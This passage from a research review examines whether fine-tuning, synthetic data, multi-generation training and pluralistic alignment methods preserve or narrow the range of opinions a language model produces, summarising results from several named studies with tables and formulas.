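E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p).

The variance measures how much the learned distributions differ between training runs, and it always raises the ratio. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, half of the runs produce models that split 70 to 30, and the other half produce models that split 30 to 70. The average across runs is still an even split, but two answers from any one model agree 58% of the time instead of 50%.

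The squared error ‖b‖² also raises the ratio. The alignment term 2p·b raises it when the model gives common answers too much probability and lowers it when the model gives them too little. If people split 80 to 20, the ratio is 1.33 for a model that always learns 95 to 5 and 0.76 for one that always learns 60 to 40. SFT therefore has no built-in tendency towards sameness.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two collision probabilities can differ:

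|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where q is the model's distribution. The KL divergence is the amount by which the model's average loss on the population's answers exceeds the lowest loss that any model could reach. In the party example it is 0.25, so the gap can be at most 0.50, and the actual gap is 0.285. If training brought the divergence down to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.10 and the ratio at most 1.26. SFT lowers this same loss, so a model that fits a population's answers well enough must also have about the right variety.

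The guarantee is much weaker for written opinions because the divergence adds up over every token. A 200-token opinion with an excess loss of 0.005 per token has a total divergence of 1, which is large enough that the formula no longer limits the gap. The guarantee is most useful for answers chosen from a short list.

### Tuning on survey answers

Skobelev and colleagues tested the idea on exactly that kind of answer. They fine-tuned four small models on responses to the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the options. They then compared the model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 people from that group. These are the median collision ratios for two of the surveys, where "peak" is the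 highest median for any size of training set:

| Model | General Social Survey: before | Peak | All data | World Values Survey: before | Peak | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 2.42 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.02 |

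Three of the four models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across all three surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey.

Skobelev and colleagues also calculated what share of a model's answers would have to change to match people's, because a model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. The median share fell from 32–76% before tuning to 6–11% afterwards. It was still 19–28% for respondents whose answers were not used in training, but some of those comparisons rest on only five people, and even a perfect model would not match such a small sample.

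The table shows that Qwen 3.5 2B had almost exactly the right variety before fine-tuning. Small training sets more than doubled its collision ratio on the General Social Survey, and larger ones reversed the increase. A developer with only a small collection of opinions could therefore make a model more repetitive, even if the collection is well balanced.

### Narrow data, narrow model

These experiments trained models to match the opinions of a population of people. Fine-tuning on model-written opinions that repeat the same few reasons should likewise move a model towards those reasons, and more such data should move it closer. This is an inference from the survey results, which did not involve model-written data.

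Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found evidence that a fine-tuned model inherits the sameness of its training data. They made training sets of about 200,000 synthetic short stories each, with topics spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 possibilities. They fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used another model to label the topics of the stories it wrote. Models trained on fewer topics produced stories with a narrower range of topics. The same thing happened when they varied the range of personas in the stories. A story's topic is not an opinion, but because the sets were the same size, the experiment directly tests whether variety passes from the data to the model.

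Springer and colleagues also found that adding more ordinary instruction-tuning data made stories less varied, and that the models that fitted these data best were the least varied. In the survey results, more data helped, but both findings can be explained by fine-tuning moving a model toward the level of variety in its new data. The survey answers were more varied than most of the models' own answers, while the instruction data were probably less varied than the web text the models first trained on.

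In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, which range from under 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. This may be because a larger model can fit a narrow dataset more closely. Asking the instruction-tuned models for several stories at once increased variety, but their stories were still less varied than those of the base models.

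### One source or four?

If a fine-tuned model picks up the habits of the model that wrote its training data, using several models to write the data might dilute the habits of any one. Mixing models adds some variety to a dataset, though their answers are often alike. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested how such a mixture affects a model trained on it. They used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with answers written by people, and had language models write new answers to the training questions. A Llama 3.1 model answered every question for the single-source version, and four models, including that one, each answered a quarter of them for the multi-source version. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the single-source, multi-source or human answers.

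The model-written answers were longer than the human ones, averaging 243 tokens compared with 79, and less varied in wording. On a scale based on Self-BLEU, where 100 means no repeated word sequences, the human answers averaged 89.2. Schaffelder and Gatt report an average of 79.6 for the models, but this must be a mistake, because it is lower than their averages for small (82.3), medium (80.3) and large models (82.0). The scores of the 12 individual models average 81.5, so the gap is about 7.6 points instead of 9.6. Even that may overstate the difference, since the scores measure repetition within each answer and longer answers have more room for it.

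Their main measure of the trained models is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token that actually appears a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Text that a model finds predictable has a low perplexity.

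Schaffelder and Gatt used perplexity in two ways. They had the original Llama models score the text that the tuned models wrote, where a higher number means that the text departs further from Llama's usual output. They also had the tuned models score unseen human answers, where a lower number means that the model predicts human writing better. These averages are for the 8B model with data from small models and the 70B model with data from medium-sized ones:

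| Training answers from | 8B: its own text | 8B: human text | 70B: its own text | 70B: human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.30 | 8.33 | 1.20 | 5.94 |
| One model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 1.15 | 5.86 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 1.26 | 4.42 |
| People | 2.68 | 4.34 | 2.41 | 3.68 |

Fine-tuning on answers from one model made the tuned models' text slightly more predictable and the 8B model worse at predicting people. With answers from four models, both measures moved toward the human results, but text predictability moved only a small part of the way.

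The number of sources may not fully explain the improvement. The single source was always a Llama model, and in each size group the Llama model had the least varied wording of the four. Training Llama on Llama's answers also reinforces what it already does. Schaffelder and Gatt did not include a comparison with a single source from another model family, which would show how much of the improvement comes from mixing sources and how much from using models other than Llama.

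Higher perplexity is also not the same as more variety, because bad writing is hard to predict too. When Schaffelder and Gatt had a judge rate responses to harmful requests for quality, the 8B model trained on human answers scored 2.8 out of 5, while the versions trained on model-written answers scored 4.9. (Fine-tuning also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests in most conditions, whether people or models had written the data.)

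Direct measures of variety were less encouraging. Across a sample of 100 answers, the 70B model's wording was more varied after multi-source training than after single-source training, but the 8B model's was slightly less varied. Variety of meaning did not differ significantly. The answers were to different questions, so these comparisons cannot show whether a model trained on four sources would give a wider range of opinions on one question.

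The choice of training data also affected how the models judged other text, which matters if a developer uses a model to decide which opinions to keep. Schaffelder and Gatt had the tuned models compare pairs of news summaries and measured how much more often each model favoured the Llama summary over those of other models. For the 8B model, this self-preference score was 0.258 before tuning, 0.193 after single-source training, 0.159 after multi-source training and −0.013 after training on human answers. For the 70B model, training on human answers lowered the score from 0.238 to 0.060.

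After training on human answers, the 8B model chose the summaries of every model, and those of people, between 49% and 51% of the time. It may have lost its bias, but it may instead have lost the ability to tell the summaries apart. The bias also nearly disappeared when the judges rated summaries one at a time, so a developer could try that before retraining a model.

### When more variety does not help

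Mixing sources also changes how closely the data resemble human writing, which can matter more than their diversity. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated training sets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were unique. They fine-tuned three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and measured each model's loss on human-written data.

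When the training data were entirely model-written, more diverse sets generally gave better results, but none matched human data of the same size. Replacing even 10% of a human dataset with generated examples raised the loss. But when Zhu and colleagues started with only about 2,200 human question-answering examples and kept adding generated ones, the loss fell. The less diverse additions helped more, especially for a model with 1 billion parameters, though that model got worse again when generated data made up about 80% of the total.

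For story completion, adding generated stories made the training set more diverse at first but gradually made the model worse. The generated stories were much further from the human data than the generated questions and answers were, with a KL divergence of 2.5 to 3.0 compared with about 0.01. The most diverse stories were the furthest away. Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderately diverse generated data can help when human data are scarce, as long as the generated data stay close to the human distribution.

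That conclusion fits the collision results, since both depend on distance from a target. It supports a warning that prompts for unusual opinions may raise a diversity score by adding views that hardly anyone holds. But Zhu and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted human text, not how varied the models' answers were, and diversity of five-word sequences is a poor measure of diversity of viewpoint.

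### What happens over several generations?

A developer who trains a model on curated opinions from another model does one round of training on model output. If later developers collect opinions from the new model, train another on them, and so on, small losses of rare content can accumulate over the rounds. This loss is called model collapse.

Suppose 5% of people think that leaving a party early is rude only if the host has cooked. A developer collects 20 opinions and trains a model that reproduces their proportions perfectly. A second developer trains a model in the same way on 20 opinions sampled from the first model, and so on. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the first 20 opinions do not include the rare view, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. On average, the probability that two opinions differ falls by a twentieth in each generation, to about 60% of its original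 value after ten. This loss comes entirely from sampling error, because each model reproduces the proportions in its training data without bias.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two further sources of error: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best fit. The review also notes that the loop can start with a model pretrained on real data, which developers then repeatedly fine-tune on generated data. This is the case that matters here. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes two ways to run the loop. A developer can train a fresh copy of the original base model on each new dataset or keep training the latest model, in which case earlier changes to the model carry over as well as the data.

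Whether variety disappears depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs for a simple model that learns a bell curve. If each generation of the model replaces the previous data with its own samples, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If each generation adds its samples to the original data and everything generated since, the variance settles at a fixed fraction of its starting value, about 92% with 20 samples per generation. This suggests keeping human opinions in the training set even after a model can imitate them.

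Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Zhu and colleagues cite one group that found adding data prevents collapse and another that found even 1% of generated data can cause it. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists six definitions, which range from any increase in error to the complete loss of variance. Under one of them, collapse includes a reduced benefit from further training data, which a small share of generated data might cause without removing any rare views.

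Selection can undo the protection that comes from adding data. Qiao and colleagues prove that, in the bell-curve model, if each generation keeps only the samples closest to some ideal, the variance shrinks to zero even when the old data stay in the pool. The variance falls quickly at first and then more slowly. They describe the ideal as a local target, such as the records of a single hospital, but the same mathematics applies to filters based on people's preferences.

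The experiments used images and measured recall, the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones covered, after ten rounds of selection against a small, skewed set of real images. On one dataset, three existing selection methods had recall between 0.35 and 0.47, compared with 0.48 for random selection. On the other two datasets, those methods did as well as random selection or better. Filters based on references from several parties had the highest recall on all three, at up to 0.58, 0.71 and 0.71.

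For opinions, a quality filter that favors one group's idea of a good argument would be equivalent to a skewed reference. Applying it once would remove some unusual opinions, and applying it in every generation could remove nearly all of them. This extrapolates from images to text, and none of these studies tested it on contested questions.

### Whose views disappear first?

Sampling error is most likely to remove views that were already rare, and some groups' views are rare in the data because those groups have written little online. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse therefore threatens marginalised communities and speakers of languages with little text available for training more than others. They warn that models could become narrow and keep repeating the most common patterns, rather than write nonsense.

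They argue that generated text more easily outnumbers a small body of real text, and that communities that cannot afford to collect more data are more likely to fill the gap with generated data, which puts the little real data they have at greater risk. They also argue that filters meant to remove generated text may mistake uncommon but authentic language for an error. For example, a filter might delete a community's own use of a slur it has reclaimed but keep conventional text about the community.

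Training on generated data may also mean that a model needs more data to improve. Jarvis and colleagues give an example from a theoretical model in which reducing error tenfold normally means going from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If 10% of the data are generated, it takes 100,000 examples. They acknowledge that the theoretical model may be too pessimistic.

Most of this is a reasoned hypothesis, not a measured effect. Jarvis and colleagues accept that the most dramatic collapses often come from experiments that replace all the real data, which they consider unrealistic. They also note that some simplification can be useful, since human languages become more regular as each generation learns them from the last. The concern still applies directly to the proposal, because the models in the earlier comparisons tended to miss arguments that only one person had made, and the next model cannot learn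 those arguments from a dataset that lacks them.

### Which stage of training loses the variety?

Most developers train a model in several stages after pretraining, so its answers depend on later training as well as on the opinions used for SFT. Zhang and colleagues saw answers lose variety during both SFT and preference training, while Parikh saw most of the loss during SFT.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. The study covers Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a version from every training stage. Two of its branches, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages with different data. The first stage is SFT, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. The last is reinforcement learning,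 which rewards answers that pass a check. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies only reinforcement learning to the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured their mean pairwise cosine distance. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
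| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think branch's loss of variety came during SFT, which used 2.3 million worked solutions from just two models. Instruct started from the already narrow Think model, but its SFT data came from a wider range of sources, and this SFT typically restored about 40% of the variety that Think had lost. DPO then removed much of the variety that remained. The recovery during SFT is further evidence that broader data help, although the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task.

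The Think models' answers lost variety because training changed which answers the models tend to give, not because the models reason before answering. When Karouzos and colleagues made the models answer directly, the answers were no more varied and were less accurate on many tasks.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because base models make more mistakes and mistakes can differ in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one coding test. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the Think and Instruct stories.

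The task closest to opinions used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that include contested topics (unrelated to the story-writing study of the same name). On this task, Think lost 78% of its diversity. But embeddings are poor at separating opposite stances, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. By this measure, Think's answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. The classifier cannot distinguish different points of view from plain inconsistency.

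On a creative writing task, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording would have wrongly concluded that training had made the model more varied.

The practical difficulty for the proposal is that a later training stage can remove the variety that the curated opinions added. Broad SFT data gave Instruct more variety than Think after the SFT stage, but the two branches ended up almost equally varied.

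### Can training preserve variety?

A developer can also change the SFT objective instead of the data. Skobelev and colleagues mention several methods that do this, including GEM and TOFU. GEM adds a term that discourages the model from concentrating its probability on a few answers, while TOFU emphasizes infrequent patterns that ordinary SFT neglects. Skobelev and colleagues' own results suggest that plain SFT can be enough when the data are plentiful and come from the right population, but there is a clearer reason to use these methods when the data are narrow.

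Springer and colleagues go further and separate what an answer is about from how the model expresses it. If x is a request, y a response and z a short description of the response's content, the probability of a response is

p(y | x) = Σ_z r(z | x) · q(y | x, z).

For a question about leaving a party, z could be the value that an opinion appeals to, so r is how often the model picks each value and q is how it turns that value into an opinion. Ordinary SFT changes both. Annotation-anchored training aims to change q, so that the model writes good responses, while keeping r as it was after pretraining.

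Springer and colleagues had a language model add tags to the pretraining documents, such as "TOPIC: family relationships". The new model learned to write tags before each passage. The fine-tuning data included tags for every response, but the model was trained to predict them in only a small number of formatting examples. When someone sends a request, the model writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

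Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.30 for variety on an entropy scale, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.56 for the standard base model, so the method avoided about 85% of the loss of variety. Average accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. In the experiment with restricted story collections, the range of personas hardly depended on how many personas were in the fine-tuning data.

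The method worked best with tags both in pretraining and when writing the stories. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.67 with both, 7.06 without tags in pretraining, 6.48 without tags when writing the stories, and 6.64 with ordinary SFT. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained model therefore cannot get the full benefit. Springer and colleagues tested only small models, mainly on creative and conversational requests, and their tags described things like topics and places instead of values or stances.

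The idea resembles criteria-based prompting, where the model names a value before it gives a reason, and the same criteria could serve as tags. Anchoring protects a model from narrow fine-tuning data by preventing it from learning how common each kind of content is in those data. But it would also prevent the model from learning the proportions in a carefully balanced set of opinions. The opinions could still teach the model to argue each view well, while its choice of views would come from its pretraining text.

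## Does training on varied viewpoints teach a model to serve them?

Training on varied viewpoints can teach a model to present more of them, and training on many people's answers can teach it how common each viewpoint is. The main evidence comes from four projects, ranging from one in which a language model wrote all the viewpoints, as in the proposal, to one that relied mostly on people's answers.

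### A student of GPT-4

In the same year, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) published the closest match to the proposal, *Value Kaleidoscope*. They had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to everyday situations, then trained smaller models on the lists.

Sorensen and colleagues selected 31,000 human-written situations from 1.3 million queries to Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that makes moral judgements. One example is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, where honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favour. For each value, right or duty, GPT-4 also wrote an explanation and stated whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. This is similar to criteria-based prompting, in which a model names the values behind an opinion. The dataset, ValuePrism, has about 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation.

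Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset. All three raters approved 91% of the entries and agreed with 87% of the labels for support or opposition. They could add anything GPT-4 had missed, but did so only 0.35% of the time. This low rate is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because thinking of a missing value takes more effort than approving one already listed.

In a second check, 613 people from varied backgrounds said whether they agreed with 683 of the entries and whether any perspective was missing. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups. But all the participants lived in the United States, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that using GPT-4 may have limited the data to the values of majority groups.

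The trained model, Kaleido, comes in sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. To produce a list, it generates 100 candidates, then removes near-duplicates and those it scores as irrelevant. Raters compared its lists with GPT-4's for 200 new situations. The percentages below are win rates against GPT-4, so 50% is a draw.

| System | Entries per list | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
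| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Kaleido 11B | 8.3 | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Kaleido 3B | 8.2 | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Kaleido 3B, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0% | 86.1% | 69.0% |
| Kaleido 3B, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0% | 27.4% | 32.4% |
| 3B model that writes one list directly | 6.8 | 42.5% | 37.9% | 40.0% |

The student beat its teacher, but training alone was not enough. The model in the last row, which was the same size and trained on the same data but wrote its list in one go, lost to GPT-4. The advantage came from generating many candidates and filtering them, and GPT-4 might also have improved with the same procedure. Raters also tended to prefer longer lists, even when judging accuracy.

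Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who found an entry relevant. The model had learned to score relevance by distinguishing entries that GPT-4 listed for a situation from entries that belonged to other situations. The project shows that a model trained on model-written data can learn to cover many considerations, as judged by people, but not that it learns how many people hold each one.

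Wide coverage can also produce false balance. To test Kaleido for this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote ten situations that they thought nobody could reasonably defend and ten that they thought nobody could reasonably oppose. Kaleido did not generate a contrary value for any of them, though they call this limited evidence because there were only 20 cases.

### Rewarding a model for covering every view

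Kaleido produces lists of values, but a chatbot has to give a readable answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used ValuePrism to train chatbots for Overton pluralism, which means presenting many viewpoints in one answer even if the user does not ask for them.

Fu and colleagues found at least one redundant perspective in 16,123 of ValuePrism's 31,028 situations. For example, the legal objection and the moral objection to an act might both be that it violates property rights. They used a similarity filter to flag suspicious pairs, and the model Qwen3-14B then voted three times on each pair. They removed the repeats and discarded the few situations with only one or two perspectives left. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote more to bring the total to five, and people reviewed the additions. They call the results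 "human reference perspectives", although GPT-4 wrote most of them.

Training had two stages. The first was SFT on 16,000 answers by Qwen3-14B, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the user. The second was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

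where R is the reward and the mean and standard deviation are for that group of answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the reference perspectives, 0.3 for listing distinct perspectives, and 0.2 for correct formatting. Suppose the dataset has five reference perspectives on leaving a party early, and the model lists six distinct ones, three of which match a reference. Coverage is 3/5, which earns 1.2 points on the paper's stepped scale. With full marks for distinctness and formatting, the total is 1.7 out of 2.

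A small embedding model measures similarity, and a listed perspective matches a reference only if each is the other's closest partner, their similarity is at least 0.70, and neither has already been matched. Without this rule, a vague statement about people's rights could match several references at once. Dropping the rule lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on situations with five references from 54.6 to 39.4. Without the small reward for distinctness, the model kept writing longer answers to pick up more matches.

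Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on new situations from the same dataset. A classifier estimated the probability that an answer expressed each reference perspective, and the first column gives the average as a percentage. They also tested the models on OP-Bench, 60 questions on which people had written their own opinions. The second column gives the average share of opinion groups that an answer represented.

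| Model and method | ValuePrism situations | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, asked for several perspectives | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Modular Pluralism is an earlier method in which one model summarises comments from several others, each trained on text from a different community.

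The scores in the first column overstate how good the trained models are. Even one with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4, which suggests that familiarity with the dataset raises scores on this test. The prompt for GPT-5.4 also specified historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, while the references consist of values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4 may have lost points for good perspectives that didn't match the references.

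OP-Bench is the better test because people wrote its opinions. GPT-5.4 scored highest on it, but training still raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428. This is the most direct evidence that training on mostly model-written perspectives helps a model cover opinions people hold, though even the best model missed more than half of the opinion groups on average.

The judge was also a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which estimated how well each answer represented each person. In the original benchmark, the judge is told to assess whether the answer as a whole represents the person's view. Fu and colleagues changed the instructions so that it assessed whether the answer includes at least one clear perspective that does. The change suits answers that are meant to contain many views, but a user might feel less well represented by such an answer than these scores imply.

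The reward for coverage weights every reference equally, so a model cannot learn from it which views are common. It may also encourage padding. For example, in a published answer on whether to play video games when there is no work to do, the trained model cites ten considerations, including the right to privacy.

A view that is missing from the references earns no credit, however many people hold it. Fu and colleagues repeat the warning that ValuePrism may favour majority groups. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that, in pluralistic training in general, whoever decides which views are acceptable may silence marginalised people whose views fall outside that range. They also cite evidence that models tend to give stereotyped accounts when asked to speak for a demographic group, so adding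 more model-written perspectives would not necessarily solve the problem.

### How a missing answer hides a preference

Preference data have a similar weakness, because people can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group wants comfort that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular answer, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If all the candidate answers are secular, religious users have to pick a secular one, and the data show no difference between the groups.

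Ordinary sampling makes this likely. If a model gives a faith-based answer 4% of the time, the chance that four independent answers include at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising the chance to 60% would take 23 answers, far more than most people would be willing to compare.

To find out what people want, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers to each.

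The analysis used two dimensions of values that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. For each request, the researchers picked one answer from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth answer was Llama 3.3 70B's default.

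Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. A developer who collected one typical answer per country would therefore miss most of the variation.

The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to classify which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. GPT-4o's classifications matched hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model scores. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

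Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53% and Indians 35%, so the 41% figure does not mean that people disliked 59% of the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues left choices of the default out of the main analysis because it usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which gave that side two options out of four. With the defaults included, people's scores moved towards self-expression but remained spread out between traditional and secular-rational values. The usual answers evidently suit many people, but those who want something else may not find it among the candidates. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

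### One model with a better prompt

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. They ask a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and add an instruction on how to separate them. Since the model writes all four in one reply, it can avoid repeating itself, as in step-by-step recall. Zhang and colleagues note that their prompt resembles those of Hayati and colleagues, but it works for any request, not only for statements that people can support or oppose.

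The prompt widened the range of answers considerably, although it names no particular values. Averaged across models, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could already write such answers but seldom did so by default. Raising the temperature did not reliably have the same effect.

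Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could learn a wider range of preferences from these candidates. They took about 5,500 opening requests from PRISM, the dataset of conversations that include contested topics, and compared three sources of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated answers from the same model, and PRISM's original answers from 21 models.

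In this experiment, GPT-4o chose between the candidates instead of people. It compared them in pairs and selected the one that best expressed a given value, simulating a user who always wants, for example, the most traditional answer. This simulated user is more extreme than most of the people in the survey, whose average scores clustered around the balanced position.

The researchers adapted two Llama models to these choices with four methods. The simplest placed ten requests and their chosen answers in the prompt, without any training. The others were SFT on the chosen answers, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO with GPT-4o providing the reward. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. These are the adapted 8-billion-parameter model's win rates, where 50% means no change:

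| Value and method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively-correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, examples in prompt | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Traditional, SFT | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Traditional, SFT and DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Traditional, SFT and GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |
| Survival, examples in prompt | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Survival, SFT | 47% | 61% | 74% |
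| Survival, SFT and DPO | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Survival, SFT and GRPO | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Candidates from 21 models helped a little, which fits the earlier evidence that mixing models adds some variety. Changing the prompt for a single model to get negatively correlated candidates helped much more. These candidates did better than those from 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered both Llama models, all four methods and all four values. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in the prompt.

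GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, so a model could score well by learning what GPT-4o treats as a traditional answer, even where GPT-4o is wrong. Zhang and colleagues reply that the comparison between the three versions is fair because the same judge labelled them all. That seems right, but the 70–80% win rates may overstate how satisfied traditional users would be.

Each adapted model also became more one-sided as it learned to favour one value. This is closest to what Ziems and colleagues call steerable pluralism, adapting a model to a particular perspective or user. The experiment shows that varied candidates make it possible to learn a preference that could not be detected from ordinary candidates, but not that the resulting model presents several views in one answer or gives each view as often as people do. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend deploying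 models tuned in this way.

People did make the choices in Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate answers. In the first turn of each conversation, people saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. They also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

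At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset roughly shows how preferences divide on the same question. But the instructions for generating the shared prompts excluded politics, hate speech and several other sensitive subjects, though annotators could raise them in their own prompts. Recruitment was also uneven, since all annotators needed some English and 69% of those in India were men. Zhang and colleagues therefore also provide a smaller group of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

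### Learning how common each answer is

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on proportions. The researchers trained models mainly on how different people answer the same kinds of questions. Their collection, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 sources. It includes survey answers, preferences between chatbot responses and labels for subjective tasks, as well as poems, synthetic text and random numbers.

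Ordinary SFT usually shows a model one answer at a time. Spectrum Tuning combines a description of the task with a whole series of answers, often from the same person, and calculates the loss only on the answers:

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁, xⱼ),

where z is the description, xⱼ is the j-th question and yⱼ is its answer. Before the first answer, the model knows nothing about the individual, so it learns the population's proportions, as in ordinary SFT. Later, it can use what the person has already said. If 30% of people think it is rude to leave a party early, the model should start at 0.3, then raise its estimate if the person has called it rude to arrive late. The model sees each example only once, since repeated passes could lead it to memorise particular answers instead of learning how common they are.

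Sorensen and colleagues trained three pretrained models and tested them on seven datasets from sources they had not used in training. They measured the gap between the model's probabilities and the target distribution by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. No language model acted as judge. The results for two datasets of people's opinions were:

| Dataset and model | Pretrained only | Standard instruction tuning | Spectrum Tuning |
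|---|---|---|---|
| International surveys, Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| International surveys, Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| International surveys, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Political questions, Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Political questions, Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Political questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

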